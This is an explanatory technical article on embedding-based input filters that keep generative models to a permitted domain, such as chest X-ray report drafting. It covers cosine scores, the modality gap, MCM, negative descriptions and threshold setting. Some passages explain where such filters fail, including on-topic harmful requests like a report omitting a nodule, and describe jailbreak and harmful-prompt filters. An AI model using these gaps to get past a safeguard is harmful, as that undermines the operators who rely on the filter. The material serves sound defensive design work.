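# Embedding-based input filters that restrict generative models to a permitted domain, and how they fail

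## What an embedding-based input filter does

An embedding-based input filter checks inputs before they reach a generative model and lets through only those close to a permitted topic. It uses a neural network to convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close this is to the embeddings of descriptions or examples of the topic. The filter is useful when a model can respond to almost anything but its operator wants it for one job.

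Drafting radiology reports is one such job. Aidoc, a company that sells AI to hospitals, has developed First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text for a clinician to approve (Aidoc, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given First Read its Breakthrough Device Designation, which is intended to speed up access to new devices. It has given the same designation to Harrison.ai's report-drafting software, which remains investigational and has no FDA clearance, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

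Suppose a hospital runs a tool of this kind for chest X-rays only, and it receives a chest X-ray, a knee X-ray and a photo of a dog. The tool should draft a report on the chest X-ray and refuse the other two. The knee X-ray is more likely to be sent by mistake. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) point out that hospital staff label radiographs partly by hand. When a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, the labels can get mixed up, and a knee X-ray then reaches software that looks for lung disease. Wollek and colleagues assume that photographs do not occur in a radiology department's image pipeline at all. That is a fair assumption about an archive, but not about a tool that lets users upload files.

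### Why the model answers anyway

A medical vision-language model is a generative model that takes a medical image and a text request and writes text. Its image encoder converts any grid of pixels into numbers, and the model computes its answer from those numbers, so nothing in this procedure stops it from processing a photo of a dog. A refusal is also generated text, and the model is likely to write one only if training has made refusals likely for that kind of input.

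Earlier systems had no way to reject an input outside their domain. Wollek and colleagues gave radiographs of other body parts to CheXnet, a widely used network that scores chest X-rays for 14 findings. Without an added detector, the network rejected none of them and could report lung disease in an X-ray of a knee.

Some generative models decline to answer when the image is unsuitable. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs and, in one condition, replaced every radiograph with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, declined 1,599 of the 1,852 questions that asked whether a finding was present, nearly always on the ground that the image showed no chest. It answered No to the other 253. It declined all 1,852 questions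 when it received no image, but only 840 when it received random noise. With the cat photograph, Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of the correct answers it had given with the real radiographs. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, kept all of its correct answers because it answers Yes whatever the image.

The wording of the request also affects whether a model refuses. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can combine several views of one scene, includes a condition without the images. In that condition, a larger Gemma model refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models never refused. Neither experiment involved report drafting, so the rates do not apply directly to the hospital's tool. Still, *MedObvious* (2026), which tested 17 models on spotting invalid medical images, also found them unreliable at this check, so an operator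 has good reason to place the check outside the model. A separate filter on the image gives the same result whatever the user asks. The operator can also change the filter without retraining the model, an advantage that Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, claim for external filters in general.

### From upload to decision

The filter first runs the knee X-ray through an image encoder, which turns it into a vector, typically of several hundred numbers. A text encoder has already done the same for a phrase such as "a chest X-ray". Both encoders come from one model, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a text describing it get nearby vectors. Because the two vectors lie in the same space, called a shared image-text embedding, the filter can compare them directly.

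Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the core step in *CLIP in medical imaging*. Given the labels "Chest X-ray", "Mammography", "Knee X-ray" and "Dental X-ray", the original CLIP can identify the type of medical image it receives, although it was trained on general internet data. The paper presents this as a preliminary finding. The task is easier than filtering, because choosing the best of four labels always yields a label, even for a photo of a dog. A filter also needs a threshold below which no label counts as a match.

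The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector v and a description vector d it is

cos(v, d) = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so doubling every number in v leaves it unchanged.

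Suppose, in two dimensions, that the phrase "a chest X-ray" has the embedding (3, 4), with length 5, and the knee X-ray has the embedding (12, 5), with length 13. Multiplying the matching coordinates gives 36 and 20, which add up to 56. Dividing 56 by the product of the lengths, 65, gives a cosine similarity of 0.86. The comparison below also includes the other two uploads, with invented vectors.

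| Upload | Embedding | Cosine with (3, 4) | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | (5, 12) | 0.97 | accept | accept |
| Knee X-ray | (12, 5) | 0.86 | refuse | accept |
| Photo of a dog | (4, −3) | 0.00 | refuse | refuse |

Most filters store several descriptions, such as one for each view of the chest. A simple way to combine them is to use the highest similarity between the input x and any description as the score S(x). An operator can also store examples by embedding known chest X-rays, then score a new image by its closeness to the nearest one. Both designs have counterparts for text. Chua and colleagues compared a user's prompt with the developer's written instructions in one test, and with six stored prompts, three on topic and three off topic, in another.

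The filter accepts an input x if S(x) is at least the threshold t. Papers often reverse the sign. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the simplest score is the negative of the highest similarity, so it rises as an image becomes more foreign, and an image at or above the threshold counts as off-topic. Both conventions describe the same filter, but a reader who carries a threshold from one paper to another without checking the sign will accept off-topic images and refuse permitted ones.

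A filter can do more than accept or refuse inputs. With two thresholds, the operator can accept inputs with high scores, refuse those with low scores and send the rest to a person. Chua and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for refusal and escalation according to how much risk the application tolerates. Inputs can also be sent to another system. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a gate for language-model agents that passes a request to the agent, rejects it or reroutes it, and Ju and colleagues suggest sending misdirected images to a specialist model. The knee X-ray might then still be read properly by software or staff that handle knees.

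### In-domain, near and far

An input is in-domain if the operator intends the deployment to handle it, and off-topic otherwise. The same image can therefore be in-domain for one deployment and off-topic for another. For example, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a radiology model that takes chest, musculoskeletal, abdominal, spine and pelvic X-rays, as well as mammograms. A knee X-ray is in-domain if the operator deploys this model for its full range of images, but off-topic if the operator restricts it to chest X-rays.

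Far off-topic inputs, such as the dog, look nothing like permitted inputs, while near off-topic inputs resemble them. The knee film has the same greys, bones and black surround as a chest film, and a CT slice of the chest shows the same anatomy. Ju and colleagues give a CT slice sent to an X-ray model as a typical near case and use everyday photographs as far cases. For text, Shaheen and Mendelson build far cases from separate collections and near cases from different topics within a single collection, and they find the near cases substantially harder to detect.

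Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a system was built for. They define "foreign" more broadly than a topic filter does. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the principle that a safe diagnostic system should withhold its diagnosis outside its validated expertise. With frontal chest X-rays as the permitted class, the paper counts as foreign unrelated images (a photograph, a wrist X-ray), wrongly prepared images (a side view, a blurred film) and frontal chest X-rays that show a disease absent from the training data. Many of the detectors tested handled the first two kinds, but none did significantly better than guessing on chest X-rays showing unseen diseases.

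Their detectors predate CLIP, but an embedding filter would fail on the unseen disease for a more basic reason. A filter that compares the image with the phrase "a chest X-ray" should accept it, because it is a chest X-ray. The filter measures how close the image is to a topic, not whether the model behind the filter can read the disease.

### Two errors and two measures

A filter makes a wrong acceptance when it lets through an input it should stop, and a wrong refusal when it stops an input it should let through. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 produces a wrong acceptance, and raising it to 0.98 would produce a wrong refusal. If the scoring method stays the same, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only at the risk of increasing the other. Reducing both requires a scoring method that better separates the inputs that should pass from those that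 should not.

AUROC measures how well a filter's scores separate in-domain inputs from off-topic ones, without reference to any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen in-domain input scores higher than a randomly chosen off-topic one. Suppose three chest X-rays score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three off-topic images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The chest X-ray scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 89%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that off-topic inputs tend to score higher than in-domain ones.

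A filter in use does have a threshold, however, and it can perform poorly at that threshold despite a respectable AUROC. In the example, accepting all three chest X-rays requires lowering the threshold to 0.6, which also lets in one in three off-topic images. FPR95 measures this problem as the share of off-topic inputs that a filter accepts when its threshold lets 95% of in-domain inputs through. Chua and colleagues' cosine filter for text prompts had an AUROC of 0.89, but at the threshold they set, it caught only 42% of off-topic prompts.

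Papers differ on which class they call positive, so "false positive" can mean opposite errors. Chua and colleagues treat off-topic as positive, so their false positive is a wrong refusal. The definition of FPR95 just given treats in-domain as positive, so a false positive is a wrong acceptance. Swapping the labels leaves AUROC unchanged, provided that the score's direction is also reversed, but it changes FPR95. Shaheen and Mendelson report, for one simple version of their detector, an average AUROC of about 92% and a false positive rate of about 39% at 95% true positives. They treat off-topic as positive for a related measure. If they do the same here, the filter would refuse about 39% of legitimate requests in order to catch 95% of off-topic ones. Under the opposite convention, it would accept about 39% of off-topic requests.

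### Permitted lists and blocked lists

A filter can hold a list of permitted topics and refuse everything else, or a list of blocked topics and accept everything else. A list of permitted topics should stop an input that nobody foresaw, whereas a list of blocked topics lets it through. A hospital would want the permitted list because no administrator will think to block every unwanted subject, such as dogs, knees, bank statements and holiday photos. Chua and colleagues likewise consider it infeasible to list every off-topic text prompt by hand.

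A permitted list is much harder to enforce than a blocked list, however. The developer can collect examples of everything on a blocked list, but a filter with a permitted list has to recognise everything not on the list as foreign, and nobody can draw a representative sample of that. The AUROC of such a filter therefore depends on the off-topic inputs chosen for the test. If the hospital's filter has an excellent AUROC against photographs, it may still be poor at rejecting images of knees. Cao and colleagues tried to allow for this by calibrating their detectors on a few kinds of foreign image and testing them on others, since real inputs will vary in ways the developer did not anticipate.

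Training a filter on out-of-domain examples helps most when they resemble the out-of-domain inputs it later receives. Wollek and colleagues retrained their chest X-ray classifier with out-of-domain images included, then tested it on radiographs of other body parts. It reached an average AUROC of 0.999 when those images included both photographs and non-chest radiographs, and 0.913 when they were only a few thousand photographs.

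### Input filters and output filters

An input filter acts before the generative model runs. An output filter checks the text the model has written, so it requires a full run of the model each time, but it can catch an off-topic answer to a permitted input. It may be of little use for the knee X-ray. If the model treats the knee as a chest and writes that the lungs are clear, the text reads like an ordinary chest report, and a filter has to check the image as well as the text to catch the mistake.

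### The right kind of input, and an allowed request

An operator may want to know both whether an input is the right kind and whether the request is allowed. Embedding similarity addresses only the first. For example, a request to draft a chest X-ray report that leaves out the nodule is entirely about chest X-rays, so its embedding may be as close to the topic as that of any honest request.

Chua and colleagues distinguish off-topic prompts, which may be harmless in themselves, from "jailbreak" prompts, which try to extract content that the model is supposed to withhold. Asking a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code, for example, is off-topic but harmless. Their trained off-topic classifiers nonetheless caught many harmful prompts, and the better one flagged 99% of those in HarmBench, a standard collection. But the test paired each harmful prompt with instructions for a randomly chosen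 narrow job, so the prompt was usually off-topic as well as harmful, and the classifiers could have flagged it for the mismatch in subject alone. A harmful request that stays within the subject has no such mismatch, so a similarity score gives no reason to refuse it.

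## How closeness to a topic becomes a score

In the two-dimensional example above, a chest X-ray had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the phrase "a chest X-ray". Real cosines between an image and a fitting description are much lower. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP to recognise 100 kinds of object, and the threshold that accepted 95% of the in-domain images was about 0.26. A threshold of 0.90 would have refused practically every image. Such low values are normal for CLIP because of how it is trained.

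### What contrastive training rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs by contrastive training, which rewards a model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. For each batch of N pairs, the two encoders scale their vectors to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine. Comparing every image with every caption gives an N × N table, where s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j. N entries are for matching pairs, and the other N² − N are for mismatched ones.

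Each row of the table works like a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the image. A formula called softmax converts the cosines in the row into shares that add up to 1. The share of the correct caption for image i is

p_i = exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T)

The number T, called the temperature, controls how much a small lead counts: the lower it is, the larger the share that goes to the highest cosine. The loss for the row is −log p_i, which is 0 if the correct caption takes the whole share and grows as its share shrinks. The same calculation down each column covers the reverse choice, of an image for a given caption. The loss for the batch averages the two directions:

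L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/T) ) + log( exp(s_ii/T) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/T) ) ]

An optimiser adjusts both encoders slightly to reduce L, then moves on to the next batch. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss for one image into two forces. The attraction term, −s_ii/T, falls as the image and its own caption move together, and the repulsion term, log Σ_j exp(s_ij/T), falls as the image moves away from the captions in the batch.

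Suppose a batch holds only a chest X-ray and a knee X-ray, and the chest X-ray has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the knee X-ray's caption. At T = 0.05, the correct caption has a share of 0.88, and the loss for that row is 0.13. If we add 0.50 to both cosines, making them 0.80 and 0.70, the share is still 0.88, because the extra factor exp(0.50/T) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Likewise, adding the same amount to every cosine in the table leaves the whole loss unchanged. Training therefore rewards a matched pair for being closer than mismatched pairs, without setting a particular distance for either.

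At a low temperature, a modest lead in cosine similarity is also enough to make the loss small. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and falls to 0.01 during training. At 0.01, a correct caption that leads each of 1,000 wrong captions by 0.10 already has a 96% share, so raising its cosine from 0.30 towards 1 would reduce the loss only slightly. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes the usual outcome as pairs that are more or less correctly matched but remain far apart.

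What the encoder learns also depends on which examples share a batch. If a chest X-ray is batched with holiday photos and furniture, the word "X-ray" in its caption is enough to identify it, so learning to tell chests from knees barely reduces the training loss. An encoder trained mostly on such batches may place chest and knee X-rays close together, making it harder for a filter to accept the first and refuse the second.

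### Two narrow regions

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap*, using 5,000 everyday photographs with captions from the MS COCO collection. They named it the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as image or text. The average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart, on a scale where two opposite vectors of length 1 are 2 apart. The researchers found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

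Each region is also narrow, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would have an average cosine of about 0. Pairs of CLIP image vectors had an average cosine of 0.47, and pairs of text vectors 0.51, although most of the pairs were unrelated. Both figures are well above the 0.26 that was enough to match an image with its class name. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also found that CLIP's cosines within one modality exceed those between image and text. So a photo of a dog may lie closer to a photo of a bus than to the words "a photo of a dog".

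The gap between image and text embeddings does little harm when CLIP chooses the best of several captions, because all the captions are on the same side of it. It has more effect on a filter that compares cosine similarity with a fixed threshold.

### The dispute over the cause

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. Even with random weights, a network confines its outputs to a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Each of 25 random starts produced a different cone. The image and text encoders start from different random weights, so their outputs begin in different cones, and in their account contrastive training then preserves the distance.

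Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tried to remove every cause of the gap then under discussion. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, moved the two starting cones together, and trained on pairs of identical images. Before training, a linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying which encoder had produced a vector. After training, it was right every time. They concluded that the loss creates the gap. But the centres of the two groups had moved only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.66 for a CLIP model that they fine-tuned on real images and captions. The experiment is therefore a better explanation of why the groups separate than of how far apart they end up.

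Mager and colleagues gave both encoders identical starting weights, so each image had the same vector in both at first. When they trained the pair on handwritten digits at a temperature of 0.01, the two groups of vectors separated almost immediately. They argue that two independent encoders can reduce the repulsion term by moving their groups of vectors apart, and that this happens only at low temperatures.

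In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) conclude that the gap arises mainly because captions contain less information than images. A caption usually names an object or two and omits the rest of the picture, so the image encoder cannot predict what its vector should match. To test this, they built a set of synthetic digits with attributes such as colour and thickness, then varied how many attributes the captions mentioned while keeping the images fixed.

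Yi and colleagues instead prove that the gap closes if training reaches the minimum of the loss, even when the vectors lie in cones. A gap remains only if images and texts have collapsed into different lower-dimensional parts of the space, and it then shrinks to the smallest angle between those parts. The proof assumes unlimited samples and completed training, so it is compatible with the digit experiment, which concerns what happens at a low temperature before training is complete.

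Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that the distance between two groups' averages is different from how easily the groups can be separated. Fahim and colleagues, for example, found a tiny distance but perfect separation.

For a filter, it matters more whether removing the gap is useful. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that moving the text vectors towards or away from the images affects performance inconsistently. When Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates that contributed most to the gap to zero, performance fell sharply before partly recovering. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) broke each vector down into features and removed those active for only one modality, which closed the gap without harming performance. Simply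 shifting the vectors is less promising, because moving the description "a chest X-ray" towards the images will raise its cosines, but may raise them as much for images of knees and dogs as for images of chests.

### Measurements on medical embeddings

Restrepo and colleagues measured the cones of four encoders on medical and everyday data: the general-purpose CLIP and the related SigLIP, and BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP, which were trained on medical material. Their measure, R, is the length of the average of all the vectors. It is close to 0 if the vectors point in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way.

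The square of R equals the average cosine over all pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. These self-pairs have little effect on the average in a large collection. The table gives R, and the average cosine calculated from it, for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and everyday photographs from COCO-QA.

| Encoder | R, chest X-rays | Average cosine | R, everyday photos | Average cosine |
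|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.970 | 0.94 | 0.691 | 0.48 |
| SigLIP | 0.974 | 0.95 | 0.702 | 0.49 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.910 | 0.83 | 0.739 | 0.55 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.735 | 0.54 | 0.638 | 0.41 |

The 0.48 for CLIP is close to the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found on similar photographs. Chest X-rays are much more concentrated, presumably because they look so alike. Three of the encoders fit Restrepo and colleagues' statement that R is consistently higher for medical data. MedSigLIP does not, because its chest X-rays are less concentrated than its photographs of indoor scenes (0.735 against 0.790).

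Suppose a filter accepts an image if its average cosine with a large store of chest X-rays is at least 0.80. A typical chest X-ray passes with CLIP or BiomedCLIP but fails with MedSigLIP, although MedSigLIP is a medical encoder and may well be better suited to the task. The concentration of the chest X-ray embeddings is not enough to predict how good a filter will be, because that also depends on how similar knee X-rays are to the stored chest X-rays. If CLIP gives knee X-rays an average cosine of 0.93 with the store, a typical chest X-ray, at 0.94, scores only 0.01 higher, which leaves almost no room for a threshold that separates them.

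The gap between images and texts also varies between encoders. Restrepo and colleagues found it smaller in the two medical encoders than in the general ones. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that it changes with encoder size even when the training data stay the same, mostly shrinking as either encoder grows. A raw cosine of 0.30 may therefore be high for one encoder and low for another, so an operator who replaces the encoder, even with a larger version of the same model, has to set the threshold again.

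### Maximum cosine and maximum concept matching

Maximum cosine is the score S(x) introduced earlier. For an image vector v and permitted descriptions d_1 to d_K, it is

S_max(x) = max_i cos(v, d_i)

The wording of the descriptions affects the score, and averaging the embeddings of several wordings helps. Using the maximum concept matching score described below, Ming and colleagues averaged five phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", and cut FPR95 from 38% to 35% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five phrasings did slightly better than 80. The operator can compute the averages in advance, so checking an image takes no extra computation.

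Maximum cosine has difficulty when there are many descriptions, because an off-topic image then has a fair chance of coming close to one of them by accident. Ming and colleagues noticed that such an image usually has almost the same cosine with every description, whereas an in-domain image stands out on one. They proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies softmax to the cosines and takes the largest share:

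S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(cos(v, d_i) / T) / Σ_j exp(cos(v, d_j) / T)

The sum runs over the permitted descriptions. The operator chooses T, which need not equal the temperature used in training; Ming and colleagues mostly used 1. On ImageNet, with a smaller version of CLIP, softmax reduced the average FPR95 from 69% to 43%. On 20 ImageNet classes, it reduced the figure from 14% to under 3%. On photographs of cars, the score wrongly accepted about one off-topic image in a thousand with or without softmax. These results don't cover medical images or GL-MCM, a variant that adds scores for regions of the image.

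At T = 1, the scores are very close together. With 100 descriptions, an image equally close to all of them scores 0.010, and Ming and colleagues' threshold was about 0.011. The scores are shares among the listed descriptions, so a score of 0.011 does not mean the image has a 1.1% chance of being in-domain.

### A worked example

A filter for chest X-rays has three permitted descriptions: a frontal view, a side view and a view of a patient lying down. It receives a frontal chest X-ray, one from an unusual angle that fits all three descriptions about equally, and a photo of a dog. The cosines are invented.

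| Image | Cosines with the three descriptions | Maximum cosine | MCM, T = 0.05 | MCM, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-ray | 0.30, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.352 |
| Unusual chest X-ray | 0.26, 0.255, 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.335 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.356 |

For the frontal X-ray at T = 0.05, dividing the cosines by T gives 6.0, 4.4 and 4.2. Their exponentials are about 403, 81 and 67, which add up to 552, so the largest share is 403/552, or 0.73. For the dog, the divided cosines are 3, 1 and 1, their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, and the largest share is 20.1/25.5, or 0.79.

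The dog image is the least similar to the topic but has the highest MCM score. Any threshold that lets in either chest X-ray also lets in the dog, so on these three images MCM has an AUROC of 0%, while maximum cosine has 100%.

MCM can't put these three images in the right order at any temperature T, because softmax discards absolute closeness. Adding 0.15 to all of the dog's cosines would leave its score at 0.79, because the added constant cancels, as it does in the training loss. At a very low temperature, the score depends on how far the best cosine is above the second best, which is 0.10 for the dog and 0.08 for the frontal X-ray. At a high temperature, it depends on how far the best cosine is above the average of all three, and this gap is also larger for the dog.

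Ming and colleagues prove that softmax wrongly accepts off-topic images no more often than maximum cosine at a given threshold, if two conditions hold. An off-topic image's cosines with all the descriptions except the best match must be nearly equal, and the temperature T must exceed a bound that depends on the thresholds. They estimated the bound at about 0.65 for their 100 classes, so T = 1 was high enough and T = 0.05 would not have been. The bound must be recalculated for each filter, and it can be far above 1 when there are only three descriptions and the scores are as close to one third as those in the last column.

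The unusual chest X-ray scores worst for a different reason. MCM comes from classification, where the permitted classes are things like cars and birds and an image should match only one. A filter's descriptions often overlap. If an operator lists "a chest X-ray", "a chest radiograph" and "an X-ray of the chest", a perfectly ordinary chest X-ray will divide its share three ways and score little more than one third. Averaging the three phrases into one description avoids this, but then only one description is left, and the formula becomes

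S_MCM(x) = exp(cos(v, d_1) / T) / exp(cos(v, d_1) / T) = 1

Every image scores 1. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe more generally that treating all permitted classes as one suits CLIP poorly, because its strength is telling classes apart. A filter for one topic therefore needs something to contrast the topic with.

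### Descriptions of what is not permitted

The operator can add descriptions of off-topic inputs and ask how much of the total share goes to the permitted ones:

S_neg(x) = Σ_permitted exp(cos(v, d_i) / T) / [ Σ_permitted exp(cos(v, d_i) / T) + Σ_negative exp(cos(v, n_j) / T) ]

Here n_1, n_2 and so on are the embeddings of the negative descriptions. Because the permitted shares are added together, overlap between permitted descriptions no longer lowers an image's score.

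A negative description works best when it resembles the input it is meant to catch. Suppose the operator of the filter above adds "a photo of an animal" as a negative description, with a cosine of 0.28 for the dog and 0.12 for each chest X-ray. At T = 0.05, the dog's score falls to 0.09, while both chest X-rays score 0.98. A knee X-ray still scores 0.97, because its cosines are 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22 with the permitted descriptions and 0.12 with the animal description. If the operator also adds "a knee X-ray", with a cosine of 0.31 for the knee X-ray and 0.22 for the frontal chest X-ray, the knee X-ray's score drops to 0.38 and the frontal chest X-ray's only to 0.86.

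Fort and colleagues took such descriptions from a list of likely off-topic labels, which they assumed the operator already had. Ming and colleagues object that such a list is usually unavailable, and that the resulting shares are not true probabilities that an input is off-topic. Another approach is to train a text generator to propose labels for each image, but this takes more computation and depends on the quality of the generator's captions.

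NegLabel draws its negative labels from WordNet, a large dictionary database, as *NegRefine* (2025) explains. *TINS* (2026) describes choosing them with images, by averaging the vectors of a few example images from each permitted class and selecting words that lie far from these averages. This works without having to predict particular off-topic inputs. For a hospital, though, it favours words like "poodle" and "teapot" over "knee X-ray", which is close to the permitted class and is the contrast the hospital needs most. Somebody who knows what images the hospital handles should add the close cases by hand.

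The prompt "not a chest X-ray" is unreliable because it contains the words that match a chest X-ray. CLIPN, another method that *NegRefine* covers, adds a separate text encoder to help CLIP handle such prompts.

Negative descriptions bring back some of the weakness of a blocked list. Suppose an image of a bank statement has the same cosines with the permitted descriptions as the dog (0.15, 0.05 and 0.05), but only 0.06 with "a photo of an animal" and 0.06 with "a knee X-ray". It scores 0.79 because neither negative description fits it better. The permitted share only compares the topic with the alternatives, so the filter can reject the bank statement by adding a test of absolute closeness. It then accepts an image only if its permitted share is high enough and its maximum cosine is at least, say, 0.20. This minimum has to suit the encoder in use.

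### Stored example images

For a filter that stores examples, with e_1 to e_M as the embeddings of known chest X-rays, the score is

S_ex(x) = max_k cos(v, e_k)

or the cosine between v and the average of the stored vectors. Both vectors come from the image encoder, so there is no gap to cross. The cone effect remains, however, and as the measurements on medical embeddings suggest, scores of 0.9 and more may be routine.

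Example scores and text scores need separate thresholds. If an operator puts stored images and written descriptions in one list and takes the highest cosine, it will nearly always come from an image, so the descriptions will have almost no effect on the decision. Contrastive training also supports example scores less well than text scores. Fahim and colleagues point out that the standard loss has no term that pushes two images apart. Images of a chest and a knee are separated only indirectly, through the captions that each had to match.

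A more elaborate score takes into account how the stored vectors spread. The Mahalanobis distance from their average m is

D(x)² = (v − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (v − m)

where C, the covariance matrix, records how much the stored vectors vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where chest X-rays hardly differ from one another, which is useful inside a narrow cone. The filter uses −D(x)² as the score, so that closer images score higher. A reliable estimate of C takes many examples: for vectors of 512 numbers it has 131,328 distinct entries.

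Ming and colleagues compared this distance, computed from CLIP's image features, with MCM. On ImageNet, it had an average AUROC of 73%, against 91% for MCM. When the permitted classes were 10 kinds of object and the off-topic images came from 20 similar kinds, such as wolves instead of dogs, it wrongly accepted 78% of the off-topic images at the usual setting, against 5% for MCM. It did better than MCM when the permitted class was birds and the off-topic images showed other objects against the same backgrounds, such as a boat on water. In that test it accepted 2% of the off-topic images, and MCM accepted 6%. All these tests used objects with well-known names and photographs like those CLIP was trained on. Stored examples may compare more favourably with MCM in a hospital, which has thousands of chest X-rays to store and whose text encoder may represent descriptions of them poorly.

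### A small trained classifier

The operator can leave the encoder as it is and train a small classifier on its embeddings. The simplest gives each of the vector's entries a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

S_clf(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples of permitted and off-topic inputs. It can give little weight to the directions that all images share and more to those that separate chests from knees, whereas a plain cosine treats every entry the same way. But the operator needs off-topic examples to train on, and Wollek and colleagues' results above show how much the choice of those examples matters.

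If the classifier has several outputs, one for each permitted class, the way of reading them matters as well. Ming and colleagues trained a linear layer on the frozen features of a larger CLIP, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes and no off-topic examples. Taking the largest softmax share as the score gave an average FPR95 of 54%, worse than the 38% of MCM, which needs no training. An energy score on a classifier trained in the same way gave 29%. For outputs f_1 to f_K it is

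S_energy(x) = log Σ_i exp(f_i)

Adding the same amount to every output raises this score by that amount, so the score preserves the outputs' absolute level, which softmax discards. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A classifier trained to name the right class already produces widely separated outputs, and softmax then makes it overconfident. CLIP's raw cosines are so close together that softmax helps separate them.

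A filter can also combine stored examples with trained components. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, built one for text prompts to an image generator. Its purpose is to catch sexual, violent and otherwise harmful requests, but the same design would work with permitted and off-topic prompts. CLIP's frozen text encoder first turns the prompt into a vector. A small network then maps this vector into a new space, where training has pulled harmful prompts together and away from harmless ones. The filter looks up the prompt's nearest neighbours among stored harmful prompts and among stored harmless ones, and combines the cosines in each group into a single number. A second small network turns the two numbers into an output u, and the final score is

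s = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

A high score s means the prompt is probably harmless. If s reaches the threshold, the generator runs as usual. Otherwise the system generates a provisional image, finds the harmful parts and blurs them, so the user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues call this a set-level comparison, because a prompt's score depends on its position relative to two groups of neighbours. A prompt with a cosine of 0.80 to a harmful example might look dangerous if that were the only comparison, but much less so if a dozen harmless examples are closer. On four sets of prompts, the complete system removed 97% to 99.7% of the nudity that an unprotected image generator produced. Those figures include the effect of the blurring, so they do not show how many harmful prompts the filter alone catches.

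Anyone who rebuilds the filter should also check the signs. The paper calls the two combined numbers distances, but they are built from cosines, which rise as prompts get closer. Its formula for conventional filters discards a prompt when the similarity is below the threshold, while the text describes the opposite rule.

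## Setting the threshold, and who is wrongly refused

Whichever score a filter uses, its operator must choose a threshold, the lowest score that passes. The usual method needs only a sample of permitted inputs. The operator scores them and picks the threshold that accepts a chosen share, such as 95%. With 1,000 chest X-rays, this threshold is the 51st lowest score, so the filter refuses the 50 images below it and accepts the other 950.

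Using the lowest score in the sample as the threshold would make the filter accept every image in the sample, but this is risky because hospital archives contain labelling mistakes, as Wollek and colleagues pointed out. If one knee X-ray has slipped into the sample, it may well have the lowest score, and the threshold will then admit many other knee X-rays too. The 95% rule is less sensitive to such mistakes. If ten knee X-rays have the ten lowest scores in the sample, they account for ten of the 50 refusals, and the filter still refuses 40 of the 990 chest X-rays, or 4%.

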